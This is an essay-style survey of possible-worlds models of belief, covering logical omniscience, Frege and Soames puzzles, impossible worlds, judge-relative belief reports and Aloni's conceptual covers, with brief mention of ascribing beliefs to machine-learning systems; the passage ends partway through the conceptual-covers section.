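# Whether a Single Possible-Worlds Model Can Settle What an Agent Believes, Human or Artificial

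## Possible-worlds models of belief and what they leave to be supplied

A possible-worlds model of belief represents what someone believes by dividing the ways things might be into those her beliefs leave open and those they rule out. Someone who believes that it is raining has ruled out every dry possibility, while someone with no view about the weather leaves both wet and dry ones open. Logicians use such models to study reasoning about knowledge and belief, and linguists use them to give the meaning of sentences containing "believes" or "thinks". Rudolf Carnap anticipated the approach in 1947, when he explained meaning in terms of complete descriptions of how things could be. In a 1962 book, Jaakko Hintikka applied something close to the modern version to knowledge and belief.

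Possible-worlds models of belief are intensional models, mathematical structures that give expressions a reference or a truth value at each of many possible worlds, not only at the actual one. Formally, such a model is a set of points with a subset marked off. To read a belief off it, someone has to decide what the points stand for, which differences between possibilities count, and what the believer's words (or, if the believer is a machine, its internal states) mean. Philosophers disagree about whether one set of decisions is right for every believer, and about whether an outsider could discover it. The dispute began with people and now extends to machine-learning systems, to which researchers also ascribe beliefs.

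### A domain and a belief set

In *Interpreting Linguistic Behavior with Possible World Models*, the logician Johannes Marti (2016) writes the simplest model as a pair (W, B). The domain W is a set of possible worlds, and the belief set B is the set of worlds in W compatible with everything the agent believes. A proposition is the set of worlds in W at which it is true. The agent believes a proposition P when P is true at every world in B (B ⊆ P), and considers P possible when P is true at one or more worlds in B.

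Marti's own example has three worlds. World w is rainy, with raindrops on the window. At v the rain has stopped and the drops remain, while at u the weather is dry and so is the glass. "It is raining" is then the proposition {w}, and "there are raindrops on the window" is {w, v}. Keeping W as it is and changing only B gives agents with quite different opinions:

| Belief set B | Rain | Raindrops on the window |
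|---|---|---|
| {w} | believes it is raining | believes there are some |
| {v, u} | believes it is not raining | undecided |
| {w, v, u} | undecided | undecided |
| ∅ (the empty set) | believes it is raining and that it is not | believes there are some and that there are none |

The bottom row holds because the empty set is a subset of every set. An agent whose beliefs no world satisfies therefore counts as believing everything, and Marti remarks that we would not usually expect to find such an agent.

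The rule needs ⊆ rather than =. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that if "Sue thinks that it's raining" required Sue's belief set to be identical to the set of rainy worlds, the sentence would be true only when Sue had no further opinion about anything. With ⊆, she can believe that it is raining and a great deal more. The rule's drawback is that it implies logical omniscience, meaning that the agent believes whatever follows from what she believes.

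In the third row of the table, the agent's belief set is the whole of W. She has no opinion about whether it is raining or whether there are raindrops on the window, but she believes that if it is raining, there are raindrops on the window, because W contains no world with rain and a dry window. Marti left that combination out as irrelevant to the example. A modeller could add it as a world x, in which an overhang shelters the window. The uncommitted agent's belief set might then be {w, v, u}, in which case she does believe the conditional, or {w, v, u, x}, in which case she doesn't. The three-world model fits both agents equally well, so her conditional belief in that model may be only a result of the modeller's choice of which worlds to include.

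The domain also limits which beliefs the model can express. Three worlds have eight subsets, so there are eight propositions, and none of them concerns umbrellas. To ask whether the agent believes that she has an umbrella in her bag, we have to split each world into one with the umbrella and one without, which gives six worlds and 64 propositions. Marti allows for adding combinations of facts and for splitting worlds to make room for new facts, and he assumes a different domain for each application. Many philosophers instead think of worlds as complete histories of a universe, and hold that every model draws its worlds from a single totality.

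In a 1969 remark quoted in Christopher Potts's *Introduction to intensionality* (2022), Hintikka limits the relevant worlds to those "we can distinguish in the part of the language we use" when ascribing the attitude. Here "we" refers to the people ascribing it, and the remark does not settle what to do when the believer draws more or fewer distinctions than these people do.

### Extension, intension and opacity

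Potts shows that a model containing only the actual world cannot adequately represent belief. All true sentences in such a model have the same semantic value, "true", so if "believes" operates on that value, Lisa cannot believe one true sentence without believing them all. Potts fixes this by adding more worlds. In the new model, Lisa's belief set contains two worlds, and she is smart in both, so she believes that she is smart, although in the actual world she isn't. Bart's belief set includes a world where Lisa is not smart, so he does not believe that she is.

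The standard terms for the difference are extension and intension. *Intensional constructions* (Esipova, Theiler and Champollion 2020) defines a sentence's extension as its truth value at a given world, usually the actual one, while its intension gives its truth value at every world. The extension of a name or description is the thing it picks out, and the extension of a predicate is the set of things it applies to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, Carnap's idea was to treat an intension as a function that assigns an extension to each possible state of affairs. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures in the actual world, but they differ in intension because in some other possible worlds there are featherless bipeds that are not human.

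We need intensions to analyse belief reports because of a puzzle that Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. Hesperus is the evening star and Phosphorus is the morning star, and both are Venus. Ordinarily, a true sentence stays true when we replace a name in it with another name for the same thing. But suppose a stargazer who has never learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening. If we replace the name, we get the report that she believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening, which seems false, and which she would deny. This failure of replacement is called opacity, a term that comes from W. V. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* instead uses "(apparent) substitution-failure", because some philosophers want to explain the failure and others want to explain it away.

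The possible-worlds treatment works well for descriptions. In *Introduction to Semantics*, Esipova and colleagues (2020) imagine a girl, Emma, who thinks that her house is the tallest building in New York. The tallest building is actually One World Trade Center, but it does not follow that Emma thinks her house is One World Trade Center. The treatment accounts for this because the description "the tallest building in New York" picks out the skyscraper at the actual world but Emma's house at the worlds in her belief set.

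Names are harder to model because, on Saul Kripke's widely held view, a proper name is a rigid designator, an expression that denotes the same object at every world. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both rigid, the two sentences about evening visibility are true at exactly the same worlds. They therefore express one proposition, and by the subset rule nobody can believe it under one name and fail to believe it under the other. A modeller who wants to represent the stargazer's ignorance can give her beliefs a finer structure than a set of worlds provides. Or he can keep sets of worlds and include worlds at which the evening body and the morning body are two planets. He then has to say which planet each name refers to at those worlds, which requires knowing how the stargazer uses the names, and her usage may differ from an astronomer's.

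Even the evidence for opacity depends on a step from words to beliefs. We infer that the stargazer lacks a belief because she rejects a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* describes the principle behind this inference, called disquotation. Under this principle, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses, and under the converse version, someone who withholds acceptance does not. Kripke, who named the principle, concluded that such puzzles show that our practice of reporting beliefs is inadequate in some way. He did not think that they refute a particular theory of names.

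### The interpretive conditions

An ascriber (the person who says what the agent believes) must add four things to a bare model: the distinctions the model draws, the meanings of the agent's words or states, the way the model identifies objects, and the standpoint of the report. "Interpretive conditions" is a convenient label for the four together, not an established term. The literature treats them separately, under names such as resolution or granularity, interpretation functions, modes of presentation, conceptual covers, and judges or evaluators.

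A possible-worlds model can represent only the distinctions its domain includes. For example, a commuter may believe that her train is late. A model with just two possibilities, late and on time, cannot represent whether she expects to wait five minutes or fifty, or whether she has any opinion about how long she will wait.

The third component of Marti's framework is an interpretation function I, which assigns a proposition to each of the agent's sentences. *Belief or consequences* (Tancredi and Sharvit 2022) gives the example of Hal, who thinks that "prime" applies to a number just when it is one less than a perfect cube. He correctly works out that 26 is 27 minus 1, and announces that 26 is prime. If the interpretation function gives "prime" its usual meaning, Hal believes something that is false at every possible world. His belief set is then empty, so he believes every proposition, including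 that it is raining and that it is not. If the function instead gives "prime" the meaning Hal does, he believes that 26 is one less than a perfect cube, which is true. Misinterpreting one word can therefore make the model ascribe the wrong beliefs about things that have nothing to do with numbers.

Whether someone knows which card wins a game can depend on how we identify the cards. Two cards, the ace of spades and the ace of hearts, lie face down, and a player knows that the ace of hearts wins but not which side it is on. Maria Aloni observes of a case like this that the player knows which card wins if we identify the cards by suit, but not if we identify them by pointing. She calls a way of identifying things a conceptual cover, a set of concepts such that each object falls under exactly one of them. "The card on the left" and "the card on the right" form a cover, as do "the winning card"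 and "the losing card". "The card on the left" and "the ace of spades" do not, because if the ace of spades is on the left, one card falls under both concepts and the other under neither.

The last thing to be supplied is a standpoint, which may be the believer's or the reporter's. Pete thinks that any six-year-old can learn tennis in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six. Someone who wants to sign Ann up for lessons may still acceptably say, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that in such reports Pete supplies a belief about six-year-olds as a group, and the reporter applies it to individual members. From Pete's own standpoint, there is no belief about Ann to report. Similarly, when a speaker points at Clark Kent and says that Lois Lane believes he is strong, the pointing reflects how the speaker picks the man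 out and need not match anything in Lois's mind.

The four conditions overlap. We can describe the stargazer's trouble as a matter of which worlds the domain contains, what her two names mean, or how she identifies a planet. I assigns subsets of W, so it depends on W as well as on words and cannot be more fine-grained than W.

### Three questions

Discussions of whether a model can settle what an agent believes tend to conflate three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

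Once W, B and I are given, Marti's framework determines whether an agent believes what a sentence expresses by whether one set lies inside another. Tancredi and Sharvit object that the result can still be wrong. Even with "prime" read in Hal's way, "377,933,066 is prime" becomes a necessary truth, because that number too is one less than a cube. The framework therefore implies that Hal believes it, though he may never have done the calculation. They object to treating sets of worlds as the contents of belief, and no interpretation of "prime" removes that problem. They replace containment among sets with inference from particular beliefs.

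Theorists disagree about whether one model is right for every agent and every purpose. Those who defend a single set of possibilities for all believers say that it is, and they locate the differences between agents in B alone. Hintikka's analysis, as Tancredi and Sharvit present it, similarly fixes the denotations of words objectively, for a language that all its speakers share. Others make content relative to an interpretation. Marti lets the domain vary with the application, Aloni lets the method of identification vary with the conversation, and Tancredi and Sharvit let the extensions of words depend on whose beliefs are used to evaluate them. Belief is not arbitrary on these views, because once we have agreed to identify the cards by suit, it is a fact that the player knows which one wins.

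A further question is whether an interpreter can find out which model is right. Suppose a domain contains one rainy world and one dry one, and a stranger sincerely says "Pui pui." Marti links speech to belief by the principle that someone accepts a sentence if and only if she believes the proposition it expresses. At least two models fit this principle and what she said. She may believe that it is dry and mean that by the sentence, or believe that it is raining and mean that. If she says it while getting soaked, we can presume that she believes it is raining, which rules out the first model, although the sentence might still express something trivially true.

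Theories of radical interpretation address this problem by trying to work out beliefs and meanings together, with neither known in advance. Marti proves under what conditions a pattern of accepted sentences fits at least one model. The theorists differ on how much ambiguity will remain. According to Marti, Quine thought that some was inevitable and therefore doubted that there could be a science of meaning, David Lewis hoped that all of it might be eliminated, and Donald Davidson accepted that some would remain and did not consider this a defect. Researchers who test a language model's answers or examine its internal activations for signs of belief are also trying to find out which possible-worlds model is right. Their results could bear on whether a single model suits every believer only with a further argument about what the right model would have to be.

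## The case for one set of possibilities for every believer

One model can serve every believer if the worlds and the meanings of words stay fixed and only the belief sets differ. Hintikka's analysis of knowledge and belief has this form. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets it out with a single domain S of scenarios and, for each agent a, a relation Rₐ that leads from a scenario s to the scenarios that are possible for all a knows at s. The agent knows that φ when φ holds at every scenario to which her relation leads:

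s ⊩ Kₐφ if and only if s′ ⊩ φ for every s′ in S such that Rₐss′

A second relation works the same way for belief. The belief set B consists of the scenarios that it leads to from the actual one. When someone looks out of the window and sees rain, she rules out the dry scenarios. Her neighbour, who has not looked, still considers them possible, but both people's possibilities come from the same S.

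The logician Richard Montague took a similar approach to meaning in the formal semantics he gave for fragments of English around 1970. His rules compute the intension of a sentence from the intensions of its parts. *Possible worlds semantics* (Speaks 2008) suggests that "believes" could take a person and a sentence intension and return a new sentence intension, so "Ann believes that Bob believes that it is raining" needs no special treatment. The calculation does not depend on what Ann or Bob means by "raining".

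Neither formalism shows that one set of possible worlds is enough for every creature and every conversation. Hintikka even called the phrase "possible worlds" a symptom of "intellectual megalomania". The argument that one set is enough comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker.

### Belief as the exclusion of possibilities

In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Stalnaker explains belief and desire together, through action. On his account, someone believes P if she is inclined to act in ways that would get her what she wants at worlds where P and her other beliefs are true. A man who takes an umbrella to stay dry acts in a way that works at rainy worlds. Whether it works depends on what those worlds are like, not on how anyone would describe them. Two sentences true at the same worlds therefore pick out the same disposition. Stalnaker concludes, in a passage quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation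 Processing*, that believing P is being in a state "which lacks any possible world in which P is false".

Because the argument starts from action, it covers believers who have no language. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, imagines animals that eat nothing but gorse and recognise it partly by a belief that it has yellow flowers. An English speaker can report that belief although the animals have no word for gorse. The argument also gives the defender something to say about believers who draw fewer distinctions than we do. If a commuter has no opinion about how late her train will be, her belief set can include every length of delay, and nobody has to build a coarser domain for her. (Whether this also captures someone who has never considered the question is another matter.)

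Fixed contents also make it easy to say that people agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the sentence "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics". If what each person believed included a private way of thinking of Smith, the speaker would need a sense of his name that they all shared, and there probably isn't one. If contents are sets of worlds, the sentence is true when many people's belief sets lie inside the same proposition.

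The same sets can have probabilities. If each world w in a finite domain has a weight p(w), the agent's confidence in P is the total weight of the worlds in P, and the expected utility of an action is the sum over all worlds of p(w) times the utility of the action's outcome at w. If B contains exactly the worlds with positive weight, believing P amounts to giving it probability 1. Williamson notes that epistemic logic and Bayesian models both ignore differences that matter to thinkers, for the sake of mathematical simplicity and power. These advantages are a reason to use the model, but they don't by themselves show that beliefs are as coarse as the model makes them.

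### Closure and its two worst results

Suppose an agent believes P, and P implies Q. In the model, this means that B ⊆ P and P ⊆ Q. It follows that B ⊆ Q, so she believes Q, whether or not she has drawn the inference or could draw it.

Some consequences of this closure are plausible. Anyone who believes that it is cold and wet presumably believes that it is cold. But Jago lists seven closure conditions that logicians discuss as forms of logical omniscience, and the strongest, closure under entailment, implies the other six. These include knowing every valid sentence, however long.

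The first of the model's two worst results is that every agent believes every necessary truth, because a necessary truth is true at every world in W and every belief set is a subset of W. On the model, even a child who can barely count believes Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole number raised to a whole-number power greater than two is the sum of two others raised to the same power. Mathematicians would also have believed the theorem before they saw a proof, but Jago objects that they plainly learned something when they first saw one.

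The theory handles false mathematical beliefs even worse. Thomas Hobbes was convinced that he had squared the circle, which nobody can do with ruler and compasses. If that is impossible, his belief set is empty, as Hal's was when "prime" had its usual meaning, and he believes everything, including that he never squared the circle. Speaks reasons in the other direction. Since nobody believes everything, the theory implies that nobody, including Hobbes, has ever believed a necessary falsehood.

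Hintikka saw the difficulty in 1962 and replied that his logic describes what an agent can defend. If someone could show her, by an argument she would accept, that q follows from what she says she knows, she cannot reasonably keep saying that she doesn't know whether q. Jago finds that this test does not match the logic. Almost anyone will accept that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet that is not a logical truth in Hintikka's logic. And an intuitionist, who rejects some classical forms of inference, will refuse some arguments that are valid in it. The test would match the logic if it required only that a proof of q exist, whether or not anyone would accept it. But then calling her denial "indefensible" just means that q follows from what she knows, which doesn't explain why she should count as knowing q.

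A more modest defence is that computer scientists often use Hintikka's logic to describe the information implicit in a system's state. Closure is harmless for that purpose, though it is a problem when we want to know what the agent has worked out.

### Soames's argument

A natural suspicion is that possible worlds are the wrong size, and that smaller situations, or situations that could not really occur, would allow finer contents. Scott Soames argued in 1987 that no choice of circumstances helps if certain other assumptions stay in place. Soames (2007), in *Why Propositions Can’t be Sets of Truth-Supporting Circumstances*, restates the argument with five premises:

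- **Truth conditions:** the content of a sentence is the set of circumstances at which it is true. The content of "P and Q" is therefore the overlap of the contents of P and Q.
- **Relation:** "x believes that S" says that x stands in the belief relation to the content of S.
- **Distribution:** whoever believes that P and Q believes that P and believes that Q.
- **Direct reference:** a name contributes only the thing it names.
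- **Compositionality:** replacing a part of a simple sentence with another part that has the same content leaves the content of the whole unchanged.

The argument starts from an apparent fact about the ancients, who did not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

1. They believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" referred to Phosphorus.
2. Since Hesperus is Phosphorus, direct reference and compositionality make the content the same if we swap one name. By the relation premise, the ancients believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" referred to Hesperus.
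3. At every circumstance where that is so, there is something to which both names referred. Adding "and for some x, both names referred to x" removes no circumstances from the set, so the ancients believed the longer sentence too.
4. By distribution, they believed that for some x, both names referred to x.

But they didn't, because they thought the names stood for two different bodies. The derivation does not assume that belief is closed under implication, so giving up the subset rule does not block it. It also does not need proper names, since Soames can run it with variables, or with variables and words like "this".

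Walter Edelberg objects that step 4 does not follow from step 1 and the identity, because some models give the two names different referents and contain an impossible circumstance at which those referents are identical. Soames replies that such models matter to a theory of logical consequence, which lets the interpretation of names vary from model to model. A theory of meaning, he argues, has to specify an intended model, and in any correct one both names refer to Venus. The reply is logically sound, but the argument then depends on the theorist having already settled what the names refer to at every circumstance, including those that represent the ancients' own view of the sky.

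Stern, in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, sorts the main replies by the premise that each gives up:

| Reply | Premise rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names are not directly referential (Paul Elbourne) | Direct reference | Step 2 fails |
| Belief relates people to structures built from intensions (Carnap, David Lewis, Max Cresswell) | Compositionality, in its strong form | Step 3 fails |
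| A circumstance must be wholly relevant to the sentence it makes true (Kit Fine) | Truth conditions, as applied to "and" | Step 3 fails |
| The object of the attitude is the belief itself, and the sentence gives part of its content (Friederike Moltmann) | Relation | The argument probably cannot start |
| The domain includes impossible worlds | Compositionality, or direct reference if names vary in reference | Step 2 or step 3 fails |
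| The conclusion is true and only seems false (Timothy Williamson) | None | Step 4 stands |

Speaks reads Stalnaker's reply as a rejection of the relation premise. Several of the other replies have their own problems. If contents are structured, for instance, the intension of "believes" would have to take them as inputs, and the content of a belief about a belief would contain that same intension. Standard set theory does not allow a function to take an input that contains it.

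Stern also has a variant that does not assume that belief distributes over "and", so denying that assumption would not answer it. Max trusts a brilliant friend who tells him that Goldbach's conjecture is true, but Max has no idea what the conjecture is. If a sentence and the claim that it is true hold at the same circumstances, then Max believes that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

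### Stalnaker's replies

Stalnaker's first reply is that some belief reports concern what a sentence means. When we say that a student doubts Fermat's last theorem, we may mean that she doubts whether a certain sentence expresses a truth. Whether it does is contingent, since the sentence could have meant something else, so her belief set can contain worlds where the sentence expresses a falsehood.

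But the student may understand the sentence. Speaks supposes that she believes it means that no whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two others raised to that power. The theorem holds at every world, so the sentence is true at every world where it means this. By closure, she believes that the sentence is true, which the reply was meant to deny. Stalnaker could answer that she knows the words and the grammar but hasn't put them together. Together, though, these two pieces of knowledge imply that the sentence is true, so he would need some way to keep them separate in his account of her beliefs.

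Williamson adds that the paraphrase fails for speakers of other languages. A botanist who knows no English can believe that gorse has yellow flowers without having any belief about an English sentence. The paraphrase also doesn't obviously help with the ancients. Step 4 mentions the two names without using either, and, as Stern points out, the ancients seem to have understood that step much as we do.

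Stalnaker's second reply does keep pieces of knowledge apart. A person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which guides her in different situations. The domain W stays the same, but she has several belief sets, B₁, B₂ and so on. If P holds throughout B₁ and "if P then Q" holds throughout B₂, Q may not hold throughout either. In an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, two people who both know how to spell "dreamt" try to think of an English word that ends in "mt", and only one succeeds. The other would answer correctly if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo give such a person a separate probability function for each kind of task.

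The proposal explains failures to bring information together better than it explains failures to calculate. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports an objection from Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang. Suppose a student can see, in a single sitting, that s₁ implies s₂ and that s₂ implies s₃, but not that s₁ implies s₃. One probability function covers the whole sitting, and because it respects the first two implications, it must respect the third. Zeynep Soysal makes a related point about chess. A player can have both the rules and the position in mind and still not see the winning move. Splitting her mind further just because she missed the move would be ad hoc. Splitting also doesn't help with Hobbes, whose belief is impossible on its own and so empties any belief set that contains it.

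*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* attributes the limitation to how a system processes its representations. It uses Stalnaker's example of a machine in which one component registers whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. Together, the two components contain the information needed to tell whether the sum is odd, but no output varies with the sum until someone connects them to a third component. Explaining a person's ignorance this way would require evidence about memory and the difficulty of particular inferences. The paper offers a programme for such explanations but does not yet provide a general rule for determining what anyone believes.

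### Williamson's defence of coarse contents

Williamson is prepared to accept belief reports that sound false. He adapts an example of Kripke's about "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same shrub. Penny learns "furze" from samples with yellow flowers and "gorse" from samples without any, and she doesn't realise that the words name one plant. We want to say that she believes that furze has yellow flowers but doesn't believe that gorse does. However, "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" have the same structure and differ only by a synonym. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, both reports are true or both are false.

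One could reply that "believes" is sensitive to context, so the word we use for the shrub indicates how Penny must think of it. Williamson considers this ad hoc, because we normally report beliefs without caring how the believer would put them. But he admits that politeness and implication do not explain everything. Saying that the professor is sober this morning may suggest that he is often drunk, but that doesn't entitle anyone to deny that he is sober. Yet people do flatly deny that Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers. Williamson concludes that they are making a systematic mistake. According to Stern, Williamson attributes the mistake to a rule of thumb. We ask whether the believer would accept the sentence after "that", which usually gives the right answer, but not in cases like Penny's.

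The case is strongest for synonyms, where it is hard to find any difference in meaning that could separate the reports. It is less persuasive as a general defence of closure. Applied to mathematics, it would imply that people who say they have no opinion about an unproved theorem are wrong about themselves whenever the theorem is true. The coarse report also has a practical drawback. If Penny wants yellow flowers and we offer her a choice between a field labelled "furze" and one labelled "gorse", we cannot use the report to predict which she will choose. Stern worries that a theory can fit the evidence too loosely as well as too closely, and he prefers to let the belief relation itself vary with context.

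### Adding impossible worlds

By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind about omniscience and accepted that people fail to know some consequences of what they know. He gave up the assumption that every world compatible with someone's knowledge is logically possible, since a world might contain a contradiction too deep for that person to notice. Adding such worlds to the domain blocks the derivation of closure, because P may now hold at a world in B where Q does not.

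Hintikka wanted to admit only some impossible worlds. As Jago explains, he treated a sentence with "every" and "some" as a game in which players draw objects from an urn, one draw for each nested quantifier. The contents of the urn stay the same in an ordinary world but change in an impossible one, too late for someone who thinks only a few draws ahead to notice. For example, an urn might hold a red object and a green one, and the red one might vanish after two draws. "Something is red" needs one draw and is true. "Whatever you draw first, and whatever you draw second, something is red" needs a third draw and is false, although the two sentences are equivalent in ordinary logic. An agent who can think only two draws ahead can therefore believe the first sentence without believing the second.

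This measure of difficulty is elegant but covers only one kind. "And", "or" and "not" involve no draws, so an agent still believes every tautology built from them alone, even those too long to read in a lifetime.

The obvious remedy is to let an impossible world be any set of sentences. Hobbes can then have a world where he squares the circle and two and two still make four, but the model no longer explains why an agent believes one thing given that she believes another. For any list of sentences she accepts, there is a world at which exactly those sentences are true, and a belief set containing only that world reproduces the list. Jago similarly thinks that Cresswell's version of the approach, once amended, collapses into a theory of belief in sentences. That would be awkward for Stalnaker, who wanted his account to include believers without language.

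Impossible worlds can also make an agent's probabilities incoherent. If a world where "P and Q" is true but "P" is not can have positive weight, the agent may be more confident of "P and Q" than of "P". *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares impossible worlds with three other treatments of logical omniscience. All four can represent the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved.

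Someone therefore has to choose which impossible worlds to admit, and the right choice for Hobbes is unlikely to suit a modern geometer. A defender of the fixed model can instead admit every impossible world for every believer and distinguish believers by which worlds are in their belief sets. She then needs a reason to include one impossible world in Hobbes's belief set and exclude another. Stalnaker's account of belief ought to provide that reason, since it ties belief to actions that would succeed, but Daniel Greco doubts that it can.

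His example comes from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east to west, that the nearby railroad ran north to south, and that the two were parallel. Suppose Lewis is on Nassau Street, wants to reach the railroad, and turns at a right angle to the street. If the street and the railroad are parallel, he reaches it. If one runs east to west and the other north to south, he walks alongside the railroad and never reaches it. Both descriptions are true at an impossible world where all three of his beliefs are true, and we can't tell from Lewis's behaviour which of them should count.

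## The case for making belief content relative to an interpretation

On the fixed model, any difference between two believers must be a difference in their belief sets. The alternative lets the content of a belief depend on how we interpret the believer, or the sentence that reports the belief. "Hal believes 26 is prime" may then be true if we read "prime" in Hal's way and false if we read it in ours. Linguists and logicians have developed several theories of this kind in enough detail to test on hard cases. These theories differ in what they allow to vary, and so in how well they can answer the objection that they make a person's beliefs depend on who is talking about her.

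### Belief reports as inferences

Mary understands "2", "plus" and "equals" as everyone else does, but she calculates badly. On a test she writes that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. Tancredi and Sharvit hold that someone who has seen the test can truly say that Mary believes 2+2 = 5, and also that she believes 2+2 = 7. That person cannot truly say that she believes iⁱ is a real number, where i is the square root of minus one. Although iⁱ is a real number (about 0.208), Mary has no concept of real numbers.

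Earlier theories do not give all of these results. On Hintikka's analysis, Mary's answers leave no worlds in her belief set, so she believes everything, including the claim about iⁱ. Cresswell and Arnim von Stechow proposed in 1982 that the object of belief is a structure built from intensions, and that we may replace any part with another that has the same intension. "1+4" and "5" have the same intension, so Mary's first answer implies that she believes 2+2 = 5. But we can't conclude that she believes 2+2 = 7, because "1+4" and "7" have different intensions. We could instead give the symbols whatever values Mary gives them. Then "1+4" and "7" match, and she believes 2+2 = 7, but we no longer have a reason to say she believes 2+2 = 5, because we can't assume that her "1+4" is 5.

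Tancredi and Sharvit get both reports by letting the reporter's arithmetic combine with Mary's. Besides the believer, their theory involves an evaluator and a judge. The evaluator is whoever is assessing the report, usually the hearer. The judge is the person whose beliefs determine what the words apply to, normally the speaker or the evaluator. Informally, their clause for "believes" is:

The sentence "a believes that p" is true for an evaluator, relative to a judge j, if and only if, according to the evaluator, j takes agent a to have beliefs from which j could infer p if j accepted them hypothetically.

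The judge may add premises of his own. If Mary's teacher is the judge, the inferences are these:

| Report | Mary's beliefs | Teacher's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Mary believes 2+2 = 5 | 2+2 = 1+4 | 1+4 = 5 |
| Mary believes 2+2 = 7 | 2+2 = 1+4, and 1+4 = 7 | none needed |

The teacher accepts Mary's answers only hypothetically, since he thinks both are wrong. The second inference also assumes that Mary treats "equals" as transitive.

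In the formal clause, b is a set of a's beliefs and q is a set of j's beliefs, while b[j] and q[j] are the formulas that result when j accepts them. The report is true if and only if:

∃b ∃q (beliefsⱼ(b, a) & beliefsⱼ(q, j) & SUBSETⱼ(q[j]) & inferⱼ(b[j] ∪ q[j], p) & ¬inferⱼ(q[j], p))

The last condition ensures that a's beliefs contribute to the inference. Without it, Mary would believe whatever the teacher could infer from his own beliefs alone. The SUBSET condition limits the judge's premises to claims that one extension is a subset of another. Every permitted inference then goes from "x is P" and "the extension of P is a subset of the extension of Q" to "x is Q". The teacher's belief that 1+4 = 5 fits this pattern because we can restate it as the belief that every property of 1+4 is a property of 5.

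Tancredi and Sharvit need the rule to be this narrow. Suppose the teacher believes that if Mary's 1+4 equals her 2+2, then iⁱ is a real number. He might believe this only because he believes that iⁱ is a real number. If he could combine this conditional with Mary's first answer by modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q"), Mary would count as believing that iⁱ is a real number. Tancredi and Sharvit therefore do not let the judge's premises be used in such inferences. They admit that they cannot explain why belief reports should work this way, and that their only argument against a more liberal rule is that it gives the wrong results. The theory fits Mary's case better than its rivals do, but partly because it stipulates this restriction.

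Hal calculates correctly but uses "prime" to mean "one less than a cube". He says, "26, which has exactly 4 factors, is prime". Someone who knows how he uses the word can say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he does not believe 26 is PRIME", stressing the last word. In the theory, "believes" makes the believer the judge of the words that follow it, so the first "prime" has Hal's meaning, and his statement is enough to conclude that he believes 26 is prime. The second "prime" moves into the main clause in the sentence's underlying syntax, where the speaker is the judge, so it means "having exactly two factors". To infer that 26 is prime in this sense, the speaker would need the premise that every number one less than a cube has exactly two factors, but 26 is a counterexample. On this reading, it is false that Hal believes 26 is prime.

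The theory also changes what we should say about the report that Hal believes 377,933,066 is prime, which Hintikka's analysis makes true. If the numeral stays inside the belief clause, the report is true only if Hal has a suitable belief about that number. But the numeral can also move out of the clause. A speaker who knows that 723³ is 377,933,067 could then derive the report by combining this fact with Hal's general belief that every number one less than a cube is prime. Tancredi and Sharvit derive the report about Pete and Ann's tennis lessons in the same way, adding the speaker's belief that Ann is six as a premise. Anyone who accepts the report about Ann but rejects the one about the large number needs a further reason to distinguish them.

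Tancredi and Sharvit's model replaces many worlds with a single world and many functions that assign extensions to words, each relative to a person and the condition she associates with the word. If someone is unsure whether 1729 is prime, some of the functions compatible with her beliefs count it as prime and others do not, even though 1729 is 7 × 13 × 19. Tancredi and Sharvit grant that worlds could do the same job, although we could no longer think of them as ways things could really be. A bigger departure from the standard approach is that they do not single out any function as correct, the way a standard model singles out the actual world. A sentence is true or false only for some judge, according to some evaluator, and each evaluator has her own model.

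The theory puts no limit on the number of readings a sentence can have, because a believer might mean anything by a word. A reviewer raised Davidson's example of a man, here called John, who means orange by "hippopotamus". According to the theory, we can truly say "John believes he has a hippopotamus in the refrigerator" when he thinks there is an orange in it. The reviewer could not hear the sentence that way without scare quotes or a similar signal. Tancredi and Sharvit found that speakers disagree about this, with Tancredi among those who need no signal. They suggest that a hearer assumes by default that other people mean what she does by their words, and drops this assumption only when she has a reason to, as she does with Hal.

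### Conceptual covers

Aloni, in *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, keeps the meanings of words fixed and varies how we identify objects. An individual concept is a function that picks out one object at each world, as "the ace of hearts" picks out whichever card is the ace of hearts there. If W is the set of worlds and D the set of objects, a conceptual cover is a set C of individual concepts such that:

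for every w in W and every d in D, exactly one c in C has c(w) = d

In a small model of the two face-down aces, L and R are the pieces of card on the left and right. The ace of hearts wins, and the player's beliefs leave two worlds open. L is the ace of hearts at w₁, and R is the ace of hearts at w₂.

| Concept | At w₁ | At w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| the card on the left | L | L |
| the card on the right | R | R |
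| the ace of hearts | L | R |
| the ace of spades | R | L |

The covers by position and by suit are the only ones that two objects and two worlds allow. Aloni then relativises "there is" to a cover. Her clause gives each variable an index n, to which the context, through an assignment g, gives a cover g(n):

M, w ⊨ ∃xₙφ if and only if, for some concept c in g(n), φ is true at w when xₙ stands for c

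To decide whether there is a card that the player believes will win, we look for a concept in the cover that picks out the winning card at both w₁ and w₂. "The ace of hearts" does, so the answer is yes if we identify the cards by suit. "The card on the left" picks out the winner only at w₁ and "the card on the right" only at w₂, so the answer is no if we identify them by position. The player's belief set is {w₁, w₂} in both cases.

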